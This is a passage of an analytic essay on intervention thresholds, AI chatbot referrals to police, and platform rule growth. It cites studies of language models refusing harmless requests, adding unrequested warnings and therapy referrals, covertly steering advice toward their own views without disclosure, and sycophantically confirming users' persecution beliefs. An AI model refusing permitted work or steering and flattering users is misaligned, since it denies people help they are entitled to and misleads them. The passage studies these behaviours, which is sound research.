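If a missed case is 99 times as costly as a needless intervention, the threshold *t* is 1/100, or 1%. Suppose the operator feels only a fraction *v* of the cost of needless interventions, because most of it falls on users who never complain. The threshold that suits the operator is then *v* × C_needless / (*v* × C_needless + C_missed). With *v* = 0.1, that is 0.1/99.1, or about 0.1%, so the operator intervenes even with people who have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being dangerous. Among such people there are 999 needless interventions for every real case, and at the full costs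 these interventions do about ten times as much harm as they prevent. Staff will arrive at this threshold without intending that result if they honestly weigh every cost that reaches them.

Each measure needs its own threshold because the costs depend on the measure. A user can dismiss a helpline banner in seconds, while a visit from the police could lead to someone losing their job. C_missed includes only the harm that the intervention would have prevented. As *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) points out, only a minority of people who see a crisis line's details while searching online about suicide call it. If a banner would save one suicidal user in 200, the expected loss from each failure to show it to such a user is a two-hundredth of a life.

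### A good detector and a rare danger

The figures in this example are invented. An assistant has 10 million users, 100 of whom are planning serious violence, and its operator can run a detector at either of two thresholds.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous users flagged | 95 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Share of harmless users flagged | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Harmless users flagged | About 10,000 | About 50,000 |
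| Chance that a flagged user is dangerous | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Lowering the threshold cuts missed cases from five to one, so the operator could truthfully announce an 80% drop. But the lower threshold also flags 40,000 more harmless users, or 10,000 for each extra dangerous user it finds. If every flag led to an intervention, a missed case would have to be at least 10,000 times as harmful as a needless intervention to justify the change.

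The average across all flagged users can hide this. At the lower threshold, 0.2% of them are dangerous, which is still above the 0.1% that suited the operator with *v* = 0.1. But among users flagged only at the lower threshold, the figure is 0.01%. A manager who looks at the average may therefore approve a change that isn't worthwhile even at the company's own lopsided costs.

Real detectors have the same difficulty. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tested the safeguards of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found signs of suicide risk or self-harm in six. A language model judge flagged all six and wrongly flagged only five of the other 594. Almost half of its flags were still wrong, and these signs were fairly common, at one conversation in a hundred. At the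 same false alarm rate, it would flag about 84,000 harmless people among the 10 million invented users.

Nelson, Wong and colleagues tested a crisis filter from Verily, the health technology company that employs most of them, in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025). On 1,800 simulated messages, half of them crises, the filter missed nine crises and raised seven false alarms. OpenAI's general moderation model raised one false alarm on the same messages but missed 523 crises. Nelson and colleagues estimate that if 2% of messages were crises, 72% of the Verily filter's flags would be correct. The filter wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless messages from another dataset. The researchers conclude that even the best filters will raise many false alarms where crises are rare, so people need to check the flags.

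### What human review can and cannot mend

Human review, like a medical test, lets the operator follow up weak evidence before doing anything to the user. Suppose that reviewers in the invented example clear 99% of the harmless users who were flagged and keep 95% of the dangerous ones. About 90 dangerous and 100 harmless users then remain at the higher threshold, compared with about 94 dangerous and 500 harmless users at the lower one. Review removes nearly all the false alarms in both cases, but lowering the threshold still multiplies the needless interventions by five. At the lower threshold, strangers also read the chats of 50,000 harmless users.

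The company pays for reviewers' time, so false alarms give it a reason to raise the threshold. This may be partly why the threshold for reviewing Ash's conversations rose. In September 2025, the judge checked each conversation four times, and clinicians read any that it had flagged at least once and that the chatbot's own classifier had missed. They found no risk in 231 of 276. By December, a conversation needed three flags out of four, and clinicians found no risk in 33 of 68. The higher threshold seems to have missed little, since clinicians found that none of the 318 September conversations with only one or two flags was a case where Ash had failed to offer help to someone at risk.

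Transcripts leave out some of what reviewers need to know. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. Some of the patients at highest risk say the least, while some patients with alarming, disorganised thoughts are no danger to anyone. Doctors disagree even when they meet the person. Liberty Street Economics' *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025) reports on emergency doctors in and around Pittsburgh who decide whether to hospitalise people against their will. Some hospitalised 64% of the people they evaluated and others 93%, although chance largely determined which doctor saw whom.

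Review can also come too late. Brookings' *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns* describes a 2025 case in Baltimore in which software mistook a student's bag of chips for a possible weapon. A school officer checked the alert and saw no threat, but the principal had already called the police.

### Which mistakes become public

A missed case has a victim, and often relatives who want to know what the company knew. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI at first defended its decision not to alert the police, warning that "over-enforcement" could distress young people and invade their privacy, as Shankar reports in *OpenAI pledges to improve safety measures following B.C. shooting*. Sam Altman later told the community he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. OpenAI's concern was reasonable, but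 the ministers could point to a massacre, while the company could not point to anyone harmed by over-enforcement.

Successful referrals also make the news as arrests, but needless interventions usually go unreported. The user closes the banner, rewords the question or switches to a competitor, and someone who has had to explain a private chat to the police may not want to tell anyone else.

Even drastic interventions can go uncounted. In Psychiatry at the Margins' *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report*, Welle, a data scientist, says that researchers have rates of involuntary hospitalisation, which he studies, for only 24 of the 50 American states. The monitoring company Gaggle tracks the online activity of about six million school students, according to Fortune (2025). *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that such companies keep their rates of false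 alerts private. The Associated Press learned through a public records request that Gaggle had sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, and homework had set off more than 200. Reporters can't use a public records request to get such figures from a private chatbot company.

### Lawsuits and rules written after one case

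Liability makes missed cases more expensive for an operator but usually doesn't change what it loses from needless interventions. If lawsuits made a missed case ten times as costly, the 1% threshold would fall to about 0.1%, just as it did when the operator bore only a tenth of the loss from needless interventions. OpenAI launched its version of ChatGPT for teenagers while facing "a string of lawsuits" over harm to young people, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). The timing doesn't prove the lawsuits caused the launch. There is better evidence from medicine, where studies have found that doctors who fear liability tend to overtreat. MindSite News' *In Pittsburgh, Involuntary Psych Hospitalizations Do More Harm Than Good* (2025) also connects involuntary hospitalisation with fear of liability.

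Legislators often push thresholds down too. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* notes that current laws do not specify what a chatbot should do if the user refuses, so an operator worried about liability may prefer to keep repeating the referral.

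A 2023 Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. That August, a 13-year-old girl's friends teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. She joked back about killing Mexicans on Thursday, in a chat that Gaggle monitored. Police arrested her the same morning and, according to her mother, strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that he wished the school had treated it as a "teachable moment".

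Her parents sued the school system, and students in Lawrence sued their district over the monitoring, so needless interventions can lead to lawsuits too. But few people would sue over an unneeded helpline banner or a refused question.

American law gives operators wide discretion over referrals. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) explains that the Stored Communications Act lets companies voluntarily disclose users' data in an emergency but sets no specific safety standard. Governments sent OpenAI 28 emergency requests for data in the first half of 2026. In the following three months, the company made more than 200 referrals on its own initiative, so its threshold probably determines much of what the police learn in such cases.

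After a missed case, people ask whether a new rule would have caught it. OpenAI could say that its new rule would have caught the Tumbler Ridge case. But any threshold passes this test if it is low enough, including one that reports everybody. No usable threshold catches everyone, so sooner or later people will ask the same question about another missed case. Psychiatry has a similar pattern. Publicised violence by people whom doctors had not hospitalised has led to calls for wider powers to hospitalise people, and officials in Washington DC and at least five states have discussed or adopted such powers, according to *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025).

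### Higgs's ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs described how such steps accumulate in government. In his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*, he argued that the American federal government grew in the twentieth century mainly because of the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War. According to Econlib's summary, the government took on new taxes, spending and regulatory powers in each crisis, then gave up much of this afterwards but never returned to where it had started. Higgs called this the ratchet effect. In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, he quotes the earlier writer William Graham Sumner, who thought a society cannot "just drop the experiment whenever we choose".

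Commenters in an online discussion at Econlib (2014) used Sweden as a test case because it developed a large government without fighting in either world war. A defender of Higgs answered that Sweden had still gone through the same crises and cut back only partly after 1945. Another commenter objected that some important steps, such as the American income tax amendment, came just before the First World War. Crises may therefore explain part of the growth of government without being its main cause.

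The ratchet differs from most slippery slope mechanisms because it can happen without an argument that leads from a mild measure to a harsh one. After a shooting, an operator might hire reviewers, build classifiers and set up contacts with the police. These remain in place when public attention moves on. To raise the threshold again, somebody has to approve a change that might let the next attacker through, and they will get little credit for the needless interventions it prevents.

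Thresholds sometimes go back up. Altman promised adults looser rules after ChatGPT's users noticed false alarms, and Ash's threshold rose after the clinicians who checked the flags on its conversations noticed them. The Lawrence school district changed Gaggle's settings after the software wrongly detected nudity in a photography class's pictures and the school called the students to the principal's office. In each case, the organisation could not easily ignore the people who had noticed the false alarms.

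### What needless interventions do to people

The best evidence of harm comes from involuntary hospitalisation. In Pennsylvania, an emergency doctor can have someone held for up to five days if the doctor thinks mental illness makes them a danger to themselves or others. Emanuel and colleagues studied these decisions in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. Each case goes to the next available doctor, so whether a person sees one who hospitalises readily is close to chance. The researchers could therefore compare the patients of different doctors to estimate the effect of hospitalisation in judgement calls, where some doctors would have held the person and others would have released them. About 43% of the people evaluated were judgement calls.

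For them, hospitalisation nearly doubled the risks it was meant to prevent. Over three months, it raised the share charged with a violent crime from 3.3% to 5.9%, and the share who died by suicide or overdose from 1.1% to 2.1%. Lost work and housing are probably among the reasons. Earnings fell by about 19% in the next quarter, and more people used homeless shelters for the first time in at least a year. Hospitalisation did not noticeably increase their use of follow-up care.

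The study covers one county, where doctors hospitalise most of the people they evaluate. Emanuel and colleagues accept that people whose cases are judgement calls might benefit from hospitalisation in places that hospitalise fewer, and their results do not apply to the clearest cases. A hospital stay is also far more drastic than anything an assistant does by itself, but an alert can lead to one. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, according to Lurye. The threshold formula assumes that intervening helps people who are in danger. If intervening makes them worse, it is not justified at any probability of danger.

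Weaker measures have less evidence behind them. Morrin and colleagues worry about chatbots that abruptly end a conversation when a user mentions suicide, which they compare to a therapist walking out of the room. Patients whose psychotherapy ends too early tend to have poorer outcomes, and a dropped call to a crisis line can interrupt someone's recovery. Morrin and colleagues add that none of this proves any particular chatbot rule harmful.

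Fear of being reported may also stop people from seeking help. Emanuel and colleagues cite a study in which patients who felt coerced into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide later, though these patients may have been more ill to begin with. They also quote a United Nations expert as saying that involuntary treatment makes people afraid to approach mental health services. In Emanuel and colleagues' own data, however, hospitalised people did not use less outpatient care afterwards. Huxiu raises the same worry about chatbots and compares it to the Tarasoff case, in which a California court ruled that therapists must protect people whom their patients threaten. Patients who know this may hide violent thoughts from their therapist, the person best placed to help.

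Even a little of this silence could cancel the gain from a lower threshold. If five of the 100 dangerous users in the invented example stopped typing their plans because they had heard about police referrals, the lower threshold would find 94 of the 100, one fewer than the 95 the higher threshold had found.

### When a low threshold is right

If each missed case is a death, a low threshold can be correct even after counting every needless intervention in full. A 1% threshold allows 99 needless interventions for each real case, and for a banner that takes five seconds to dismiss, a much lower threshold could be right. School officials in Lawrence say that Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If even a few of those students would otherwise have died, many parents would gladly accept 800 false alerts.

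Referrals can also protect people. iFeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) describes a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida who told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend before the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. Local police checked that the woman was safe and found that he had also been sending her threats. He pleaded guilty to three felonies in August and received eight years' probation. The case is good evidence for making referrals, but it does little to support lowering the threshold. According to Huxiu, he had described whom he would attack, where he would wait and what weapon he would use, so his messages would probably have met a strict threshold too.

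Earlier thresholds may also have been too high. Missed cases were once nearly as invisible as needless interventions, because a company might never learn that someone who died had been talking to its chatbot. Suppose annoyed customers made an operator weigh the full harm of needless interventions, but it weighed only a tenth of the harm of missed cases. If a missed case still did 99 times as much harm as a needless intervention, the operator's threshold would be 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%, when it should be 1%. Lawsuits that made the operator weigh the full harm of missed cases would lower its threshold to 1%.

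But an operator that bore only a tenth of the cost of both missed cases and needless interventions would have had the right threshold by luck, and the same lawsuits would push that threshold down to 0.1%. Both companies would announce that they had become more careful after a tragedy, and outsiders would need figures on needless interventions to tell them apart.

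## How training spreads caution and advice past their target

A model can also start to intervene needlessly in cases that no manager or reviewer chose, even if nobody lowers the threshold for intervening. Developers train models on examples to refuse dangerous requests, and the models may then refuse harmless requests that look similar, which researchers call over-refusal.

### From a dangerous request to a harmless one

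Suppose a developer's training examples include the question "How do I build a bomb without anyone noticing?", paired with a refusal. Training on this pair makes the model more likely to refuse that question and others like it. But the example doesn't show which part of the question made it dangerous. If "without anyone noticing" appears mostly in dangerous examples, the phrase predicts a refusal almost as well as "bomb" does. The model may then also refuse a father who asks how to build a treehouse without his son noticing.

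*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) used a language model to remove the openly harmful words from harmful training requests, and calls the wording that remains a refusal trigger. It then compared how models internally represented these triggers and harmless requests. The harmless requests that the models rejected lay closer to the triggers than the ones they accepted, as expected if the models had learned to treat the leftover wording as a cue to refuse.

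The wording of training replies matters too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the refusal statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") from the reasons that follow, and finds that the statement contributes significantly to false refusals. Research cited in *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) found that safety training acts mostly on the first words of a reply, which may explain why. If a few surface cues lead a model to open with a stock apology, it has more or less refused before it gives any reasons.

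Human ratings could spread caution further through preference models, also called reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that, in the data behind widely used reward models, some stylistic features were noticeably more common in the replies people chose than in those they rejected. If raters also liked replies that sound safe, a reward model could learn to reward caution in the same way. The evidence that raters like such replies is weak. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analysed, about 72–73% of both the chosen and the rejected replies were refusals, although raters slightly favoured an emotionally supportive tone. Raters could still have liked refusals of dangerous requests and disliked refusals of harmless ones, because the two preferences could cancel out in the overall rates.

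Written scoring rules can favour caution more openly. In *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models answer people looking for information, a reply scores zero if it gives personalised, high-stakes advice without a disclaimer or a referral to a professional. A good reply should have no unwarranted disclaimers, but the description of a failing reply mentions only missing ones. Another rule requires every reply to be safe by default for children, elderly people, people with mental illness and people in financial difficulty, so health content should contain no specific targets for weight or calories. A reply that broke this rule would better serve a healthy adult who wants a calorie target. *WildSEEK* is a test, but if a developer used such scores as a training reward, a protection meant for vulnerable users would apply to everybody.

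### Measuring over-refusal

Röttger and colleagues made XSTest, the best-known early test of over-refusal, by hand-writing safe prompts that look unsafe. Cui and colleagues later extended the idea to 80,000 prompts in OR-Bench. They also added a harder subset and a set of toxic prompts. The toxic prompts expose models that avoid over-refusal by answering everything.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) gave six models 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets, once each, in August 2026. Two language models from other developers judged every reply, and Jordan counted a reply as a refusal only when both agreed. The table shows the share of prompts refused in three harmless sets and one harmful set, HarmBench. "Blocked" means that a separate classifier stopped the request.

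| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard subset | FalseReject | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% (1.2% blocked) | 6.2% (17.4% blocked) | 15.7% (13.0% blocked) | 59.7% (34.6% blocked) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
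| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |

These models had almost stopped making the mistakes that XSTest measures. They still refused many prompts from the harder sets, but those prompts are closer to harmful requests, and people may disagree about whether all of them are harmless. Models that refused a larger share of the harmless prompts also tended to refuse a larger share of the harmful ones, so catching dangerous requests may require some over-refusal.

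On the hard subset of OR-Bench, Claude Opus 5 wrote only about a quarter of what a user would see as its refusals. The rest were blocks by a classifier. Retraining the model to be less cautious would not remove those blocks, and a test that counted only the refusals the model wrote would miss them.

Over-refusal can also be concentrated in one subject. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave several models biology research prompts, including twelve that its designers considered benign, and ran each prompt five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% of the time on the benign prompts. Across all the prompts, it refused 97% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 81%, while Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro refused less than 1%. Framing greatly affected some models' refusal rates, and one framing raised Nova Pro's to 87%. Twelve prompts is a small sample, and a developer that fears biological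 weapons above all else might accept such rates on purpose, but a biologist with an ordinary question still gets no answer.

All these figures depend on what counts as a refusal. When Jordan searched for stock refusal phrases, GPT-5 mini appeared to refuse 32.8% of all prompts, compared with 20.9% according to the judges, because the model often opened with such a phrase and then answered. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports a similar problem with a judge model. Of almost 219,000 replies that the judge had labelled refusals, 36.5% were probably not refusals. The judge typically erred by overlooking an answer inside a long hedge.

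### Fewer refusals, more warnings

Developers can reduce over-refusal by adding the missing examples. For Nvidia's open model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), developers paired safe prompts with a real answer and a stock refusal, and labelled the refusal as worse. In the treehouse case, such a pair would train the reward model not to treat "without his son noticing" as a reason to refuse. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites another project in which training very cautious models on a stronger model's answers reduced over-refusal while safety stayed similar.

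OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a change in training, which now rewards a model based on its answer instead of on a guess about the user's intent. The reward falls in proportion to how harmful the answer is, and rises if the answer helps, even indirectly. If a user asks which household cleaners react dangerously, a model trained this way could name the combinations to avoid and leave out instructions for making the gas. The paper reports that GPT-5, which was trained with this method, was safer than the earlier o3 on prompts with both harmless and harmful uses, and that it was substantially more helpful.

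Other developers have moved in the same direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. This is an improvement for most users, but a model can now refuse less and lecture more. If a model used to refuse one question in ten and now answers all ten but adds a paragraph of warnings to each, its OR-Bench score is perfect, but it intervenes ten times as often.

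### Referrals and the language of therapy

Warnings and referrals therefore need to be counted separately. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) asked 41 models for advice about 19 invented people, most of them with a mental health condition. The study described each person in three ways, as a clinician, a relative and the person themselves would. It asked every model five questions about each description, three times each, and collected 35,055 replies.

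According to a judge model, 85% of the replies recommended consulting a professional. The rate was 95% for relatives and patients, and 66% for clinicians. A relative worried about someone with schizophrenia should probably hear that advice, so the 95% doesn't show how often the advice was excessive. The rate for clinicians is more suspicious, though a family doctor might reasonably consult a psychiatrist. The judge also overcounted compared with people, who found the recommendation in 74% of a sample of replies, while the judge found it in 85% of the same sample.

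Models also offered patients less information unprompted. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug approved in the US for binge-eating disorder. When simply asked what they would recommend, models mentioned it in 92% of replies to clinicians and 18% of replies to patients. Part of the gap may be because the clinicians' descriptions always named the diagnosis, while the patients' often gave only symptoms.

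Two of the 19 people, one under ordinary stress and one who had lost a spouse three weeks earlier, probably needed no treatment. When asked an open-ended question about what they would recommend, models named an average of 1.6 treatments or resources for the stressed person and 5.0 for the bereaved one, compared with 11.8 across all 19. So the models suggested less for people who seemed to need less help.

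*Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) found that smaller models adjusted less. It compared the top comments on 11,565 posts from a Reddit relationship advice forum with replies from four inexpensive models. The models used between two and five times as much therapeutic vocabulary, such as "healing" and "self-worth", as the commenters did. Commenters used this language mostly for emotional problems, while the models used it fairly evenly across all topics. On a post about splitting the rent with a partner who earned more, the top comment told the couple to divide it in proportion to income, while one model advised the poster to "honor your own boundaries around financial security".

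This looks very much like a way of speaking that suits distress and has spread to posts about rent. It did not make the models more protective, though. On 153 posts, at least 70% of comments favoured leaving, often because of controlling behaviour. The top comments on these posts scored 0.87 on a measure of support for leaving, while the models scored between 0.34 and 0.57. Reddit users tend to upvote bluntness, so the forum is an extreme standard, and van Nuenen names safety training as only one plausible cause. Still, when he told the models to write like a commenter on the forum, the difference in hedging shrank by almost half, so they can write more directly than they do by default.

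### Advice that leans towards the model's own opinion

A lecture is at least easy to recognise. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, looked for steering that users might not notice. They put 220 questions with no correct answer to six models. The questions covered public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software choices and how far to trust AI. The researchers first made each model choose a side, and repeated this six times to establish its own position. Then, in fresh conversations, they asked the model to do one of three things:

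- argue for a given side;
- help a user who had been asked the question and leaned towards one side;
- help a user who had to make the decision and leaned towards one side.

Two judge models scored the replies from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the model's own side. The average of a model's scores when the user agrees with it and when the user disagrees shows how strongly it favours its own position, and half the difference shows how far it follows the user. A model that scores +3 when the user agrees and +1 when the user disagrees has an average of 2 and a half-difference of 1, so it shifts a little towards the user but favours its own side in both cases.

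When asked for an argument, all six models argued either side at nearly full strength, and the user's influence averaged 3.87 out of 4. When asked for help, the models followed the user less and differed sharply. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly followed the user. Grok 4.6 pushed its own view, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of replies. Every model pushed its own view more than four times as hard on moral dilemmas as on policy.

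In the conversations where the user had only been asked the question, 31% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly. The rate was 46% when the user disagreed with the model's side and 16% when the user agreed with it. In total, 85% of the critical replies did not mention that the model had a view of its own. Claude Sonnet 5's view was mentioned in 42% of its critical replies, and Muse Glimmer's in none.

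Three of the models have public weights, so Pradhan and colleagues could also examine their internal activity. Ministral followed users' political leanings almost perfectly, yet a simple statistical probe could still identify the model's own side with 88% accuracy, compared with 53% for the baseline. When the researchers pushed Qwen's internal activity away from its own side, its average score for a user's question fell from +1.29 to −1.76. A model's own position therefore does affect its advice, at least in some models.

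The study's forced choices may not reflect stable opinions, and language models did all the scoring, with no human labels to check them against. Each kind of question used a single English template, and the user always said which way they leaned and never replied. Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences to training because every model could argue either side. They can't say which part of training is responsible, and nothing in the study ties the steering to safety training in particular. Criticism can also help users make a decision, but they may mistake it for a neutral assessment.

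### Sycophancy as the opposite error

Assistants can also intervene too little by agreeing too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Ministral's habit of adopting each user's politics is a mild case. Sharma and colleagues found much worse cases in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025.

They used language models to look for conversations that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. The most common severe kind was the potential for severely distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, an assistant that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of this kind. Moderate or severe potential for any of these harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under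 1% of those about software.

Claude most often put users' beliefs at risk by validating them. In some conversations, it answered a user's suspicions of being watched or persecuted with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and rarely suggested that the user talk to a professional. A caveat or referral would have been justified in these cases. Of all conversations, 0.048% showed signs that a user had actually come to hold a distorted belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of it.

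In other conversations Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and said the user must leave. Van Nuenen found the reverse, but by averaging over thousands of single replies, while Sharma and colleagues picked out rare conversations that often ran to dozens of exchanges. A model could hedge on average and still give verdicts to people who keep asking for them. Nearly all of these users did ask, so although Claude's judgement may have replaced their own, it did so at their request.

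The researchers saw only what people typed in individual conversations with one company's assistant, so they mostly measured the potential for harm. If someone came to regret following Claude's advice a month later, the data would not show it. Their classifier was also approximate, although over 95% of its ratings fell within one severity level of a human rater's.

Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A developer that relied on users' approval to get rid of lectures might therefore end up with flattery. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. When they used it to select the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts, disempowering replies became neither much more nor much less common. The researchers suggest,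 among other remedies, that assistants periodically check in with users, which would itself be a new advisory intervention.

### Whether caution has grown from version to version

This evidence shows that caution and advice reach too far in particular models at a particular time, but not that they reach further with each new version. For example, Jordan's older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, refused more than the newer Claude Opus 5, but it is also smaller, so we can't infer much about a trend from the difference.

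The clearest series over time shows medical disclaimers becoming less common, not spreading. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked 500 common medical questions, three times each, of models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted statements that the model was not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice. These appeared in 26.3% of answers from the only 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and in 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models.

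The mix of companies changed from year to year, but the disclaimer rate also fell within companies. It fell from 57.2% in Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.1% in Gemini 2.0 Flash, and from 7.3% in Claude 3 Opus to 1.8% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three successive releases of GPT-4o in 2024 added a disclaimer to 11.7%, 1.7% and then none of their mammogram readings. There were exceptions, such as Gemini's rate for chest X-rays, which rose from 54.1% to 68.8%. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou consider the overall decline dangerous because the models still make mistakes and patients may take a fluent answer for a doctor's.

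They did not count advice to see a doctor, which models still seem to give routinely. In the mental health study by Flathers and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended a professional in about 95% of its replies to patients and relatives. The three GPT-5.6 models did so in nearly all of theirs, but the rate had little room to grow. Disclaimers showed no clear pattern across generations in that study. Alibaba's Qwen-Flash gave them to about 2% of patients, Qwen 3.5 Plus to 91% and the later Qwen 3.8 Max to 4%.

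The only rise over time in these studies was in conversations that may have put users' own judgement at risk. In more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe potential for this became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the increase was gradual, and users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude or to rate such conversations. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

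## What platform rulebooks show about growth and retreat

AI developers have published guidance for their assistants for only a few years, too short a time to distinguish steady growth from fluctuation. Social media companies have published rules on what users may post since the mid-2000s, and their old rulebooks are the longest record of how private companies widen such restrictions and sometimes withdraw them.

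The main collection of platform policies is the Platform Governance Archive, which the Berlin research institute HIIG started in 2021 and which is now at the University of Bremen. It collects community guidelines, terms of service and privacy policies, with records going back about 15 years. The first version covered Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Instagram, according to HIIG's announcement *From disinformation to hate speech*. The second held 79 policies from 18 platforms, including TikTok, Reddit, Telegram and WeChat.

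The archive updates daily, so researchers can date a recent change almost to the day. For older rules, they often use the Wayback Machine, which saves copies of web pages at irregular intervals. They can then say only that a company changed a rule sometime between two saved copies.

The Platform Governance Archive has since added generative AI services, including those of Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. Its briefings sometimes cover changes to a single word. One reports that WeChat dropped "permanent" from its promise about deletion, a change few users would have noticed on their own.

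### Hate speech rules at eight platforms

The most useful study of growth, *Scope Creep* (Mchangama, Fanlo and Alkiviadou, 2023), looks at what the rules covered rather than how long they were. It lists the kinds of content that a hate speech rule might forbid and records, year by year, which kinds each of eight platforms explicitly mentioned. It also counts protected characteristics, which are traits, such as race or religion, that a platform forbids attacking people for. The researchers belong to a free speech project and want narrower rules, but they link to the archived pages so readers can check their coding.

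The table converts some of their percentages into numbers of platforms. The eight are Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, Snapchat, TikTok, Tumblr, Twitter and YouTube.

| Content the rules explicitly covered | 2014 | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech in general | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Threats of violence, or incitement to it | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Support for organised hate | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Dehumanising language | 0 | 3 | 5 |
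| Slurs | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Harmful stereotypes | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Conspiracy theories about a group | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Platforms mostly added the most serious content to their rules first and milder content later, much like the vertical concept creep that Haslam described. The average number of protected characteristics also grew, from under five before 2011 to eight by 2017 and twelve by 2020. By 2023, some platforms protected veterans, pregnant women or the victims of a major event.

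Mchangama and colleagues suggest that the lists may have grown through what Volokh calls "censorship envy". Once a platform protects one group, another can ask for the same protection, and the platform has trouble refusing without looking biased. The researchers did not test this or any other explanation.

Reddit was the only platform that had not widened its rule since first adopting one. But it had defended a position close to American free speech law until 2020, so its rule had had little time to grow. Reddit and Twitter, which adopted rules later than the other platforms, also started with far more protected characteristics than the others had, perhaps because they copied their competitors' current rules. If we compared Reddit's rule only with its first version, we would find no scope creep, even though the rule was wide. The same could happen if the developer of a new assistant copied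 an older one's safeguards. They would never have grown at that company, and possibly nobody there would have had to justify them.

YouTube narrowed the range of content it banned before expanding it. In 2006 it banned slurs and malicious stereotypes. In mid-2008 it removed both from its definition of hate speech, and it did not restore them until 2019, when it also banned dehumanising language and conspiracy theories. Its list of protected characteristics grew from two in 2005 to nine in 2008 and fourteen in 2019, so the list was growing even while YouTube was narrowing the content it banned.

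### What a longer rulebook does and does not prove

A company can lengthen its rules without forbidding anything new. *Scope Creep* (The Future of Free Speech, 2023) gives an early example. Facebook's first terms of use, from 2004, had no rule on hate speech, but they let the company delete anything that "might be offensive". In 2005 Facebook added a ban on hateful content. It could already have deleted hateful posts under the 2004 terms, but the ban gave users a somewhat better idea of what it would delete.

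TikTok's Community Guidelines grew in several ways at once. In *Shifting platform values in community guidelines*, Chan, Su and Shore (2023) studied 25,641 copies of the guidelines that the Wayback Machine saved from December 2018 to March 2022. The abstract calls these copies "iterations", but nearly all of them are duplicates. The researchers mapped which values, such as safety and privacy, appeared together in the same sentences. They found 15 distinct maps over the whole period and chose four versions to compare closely.

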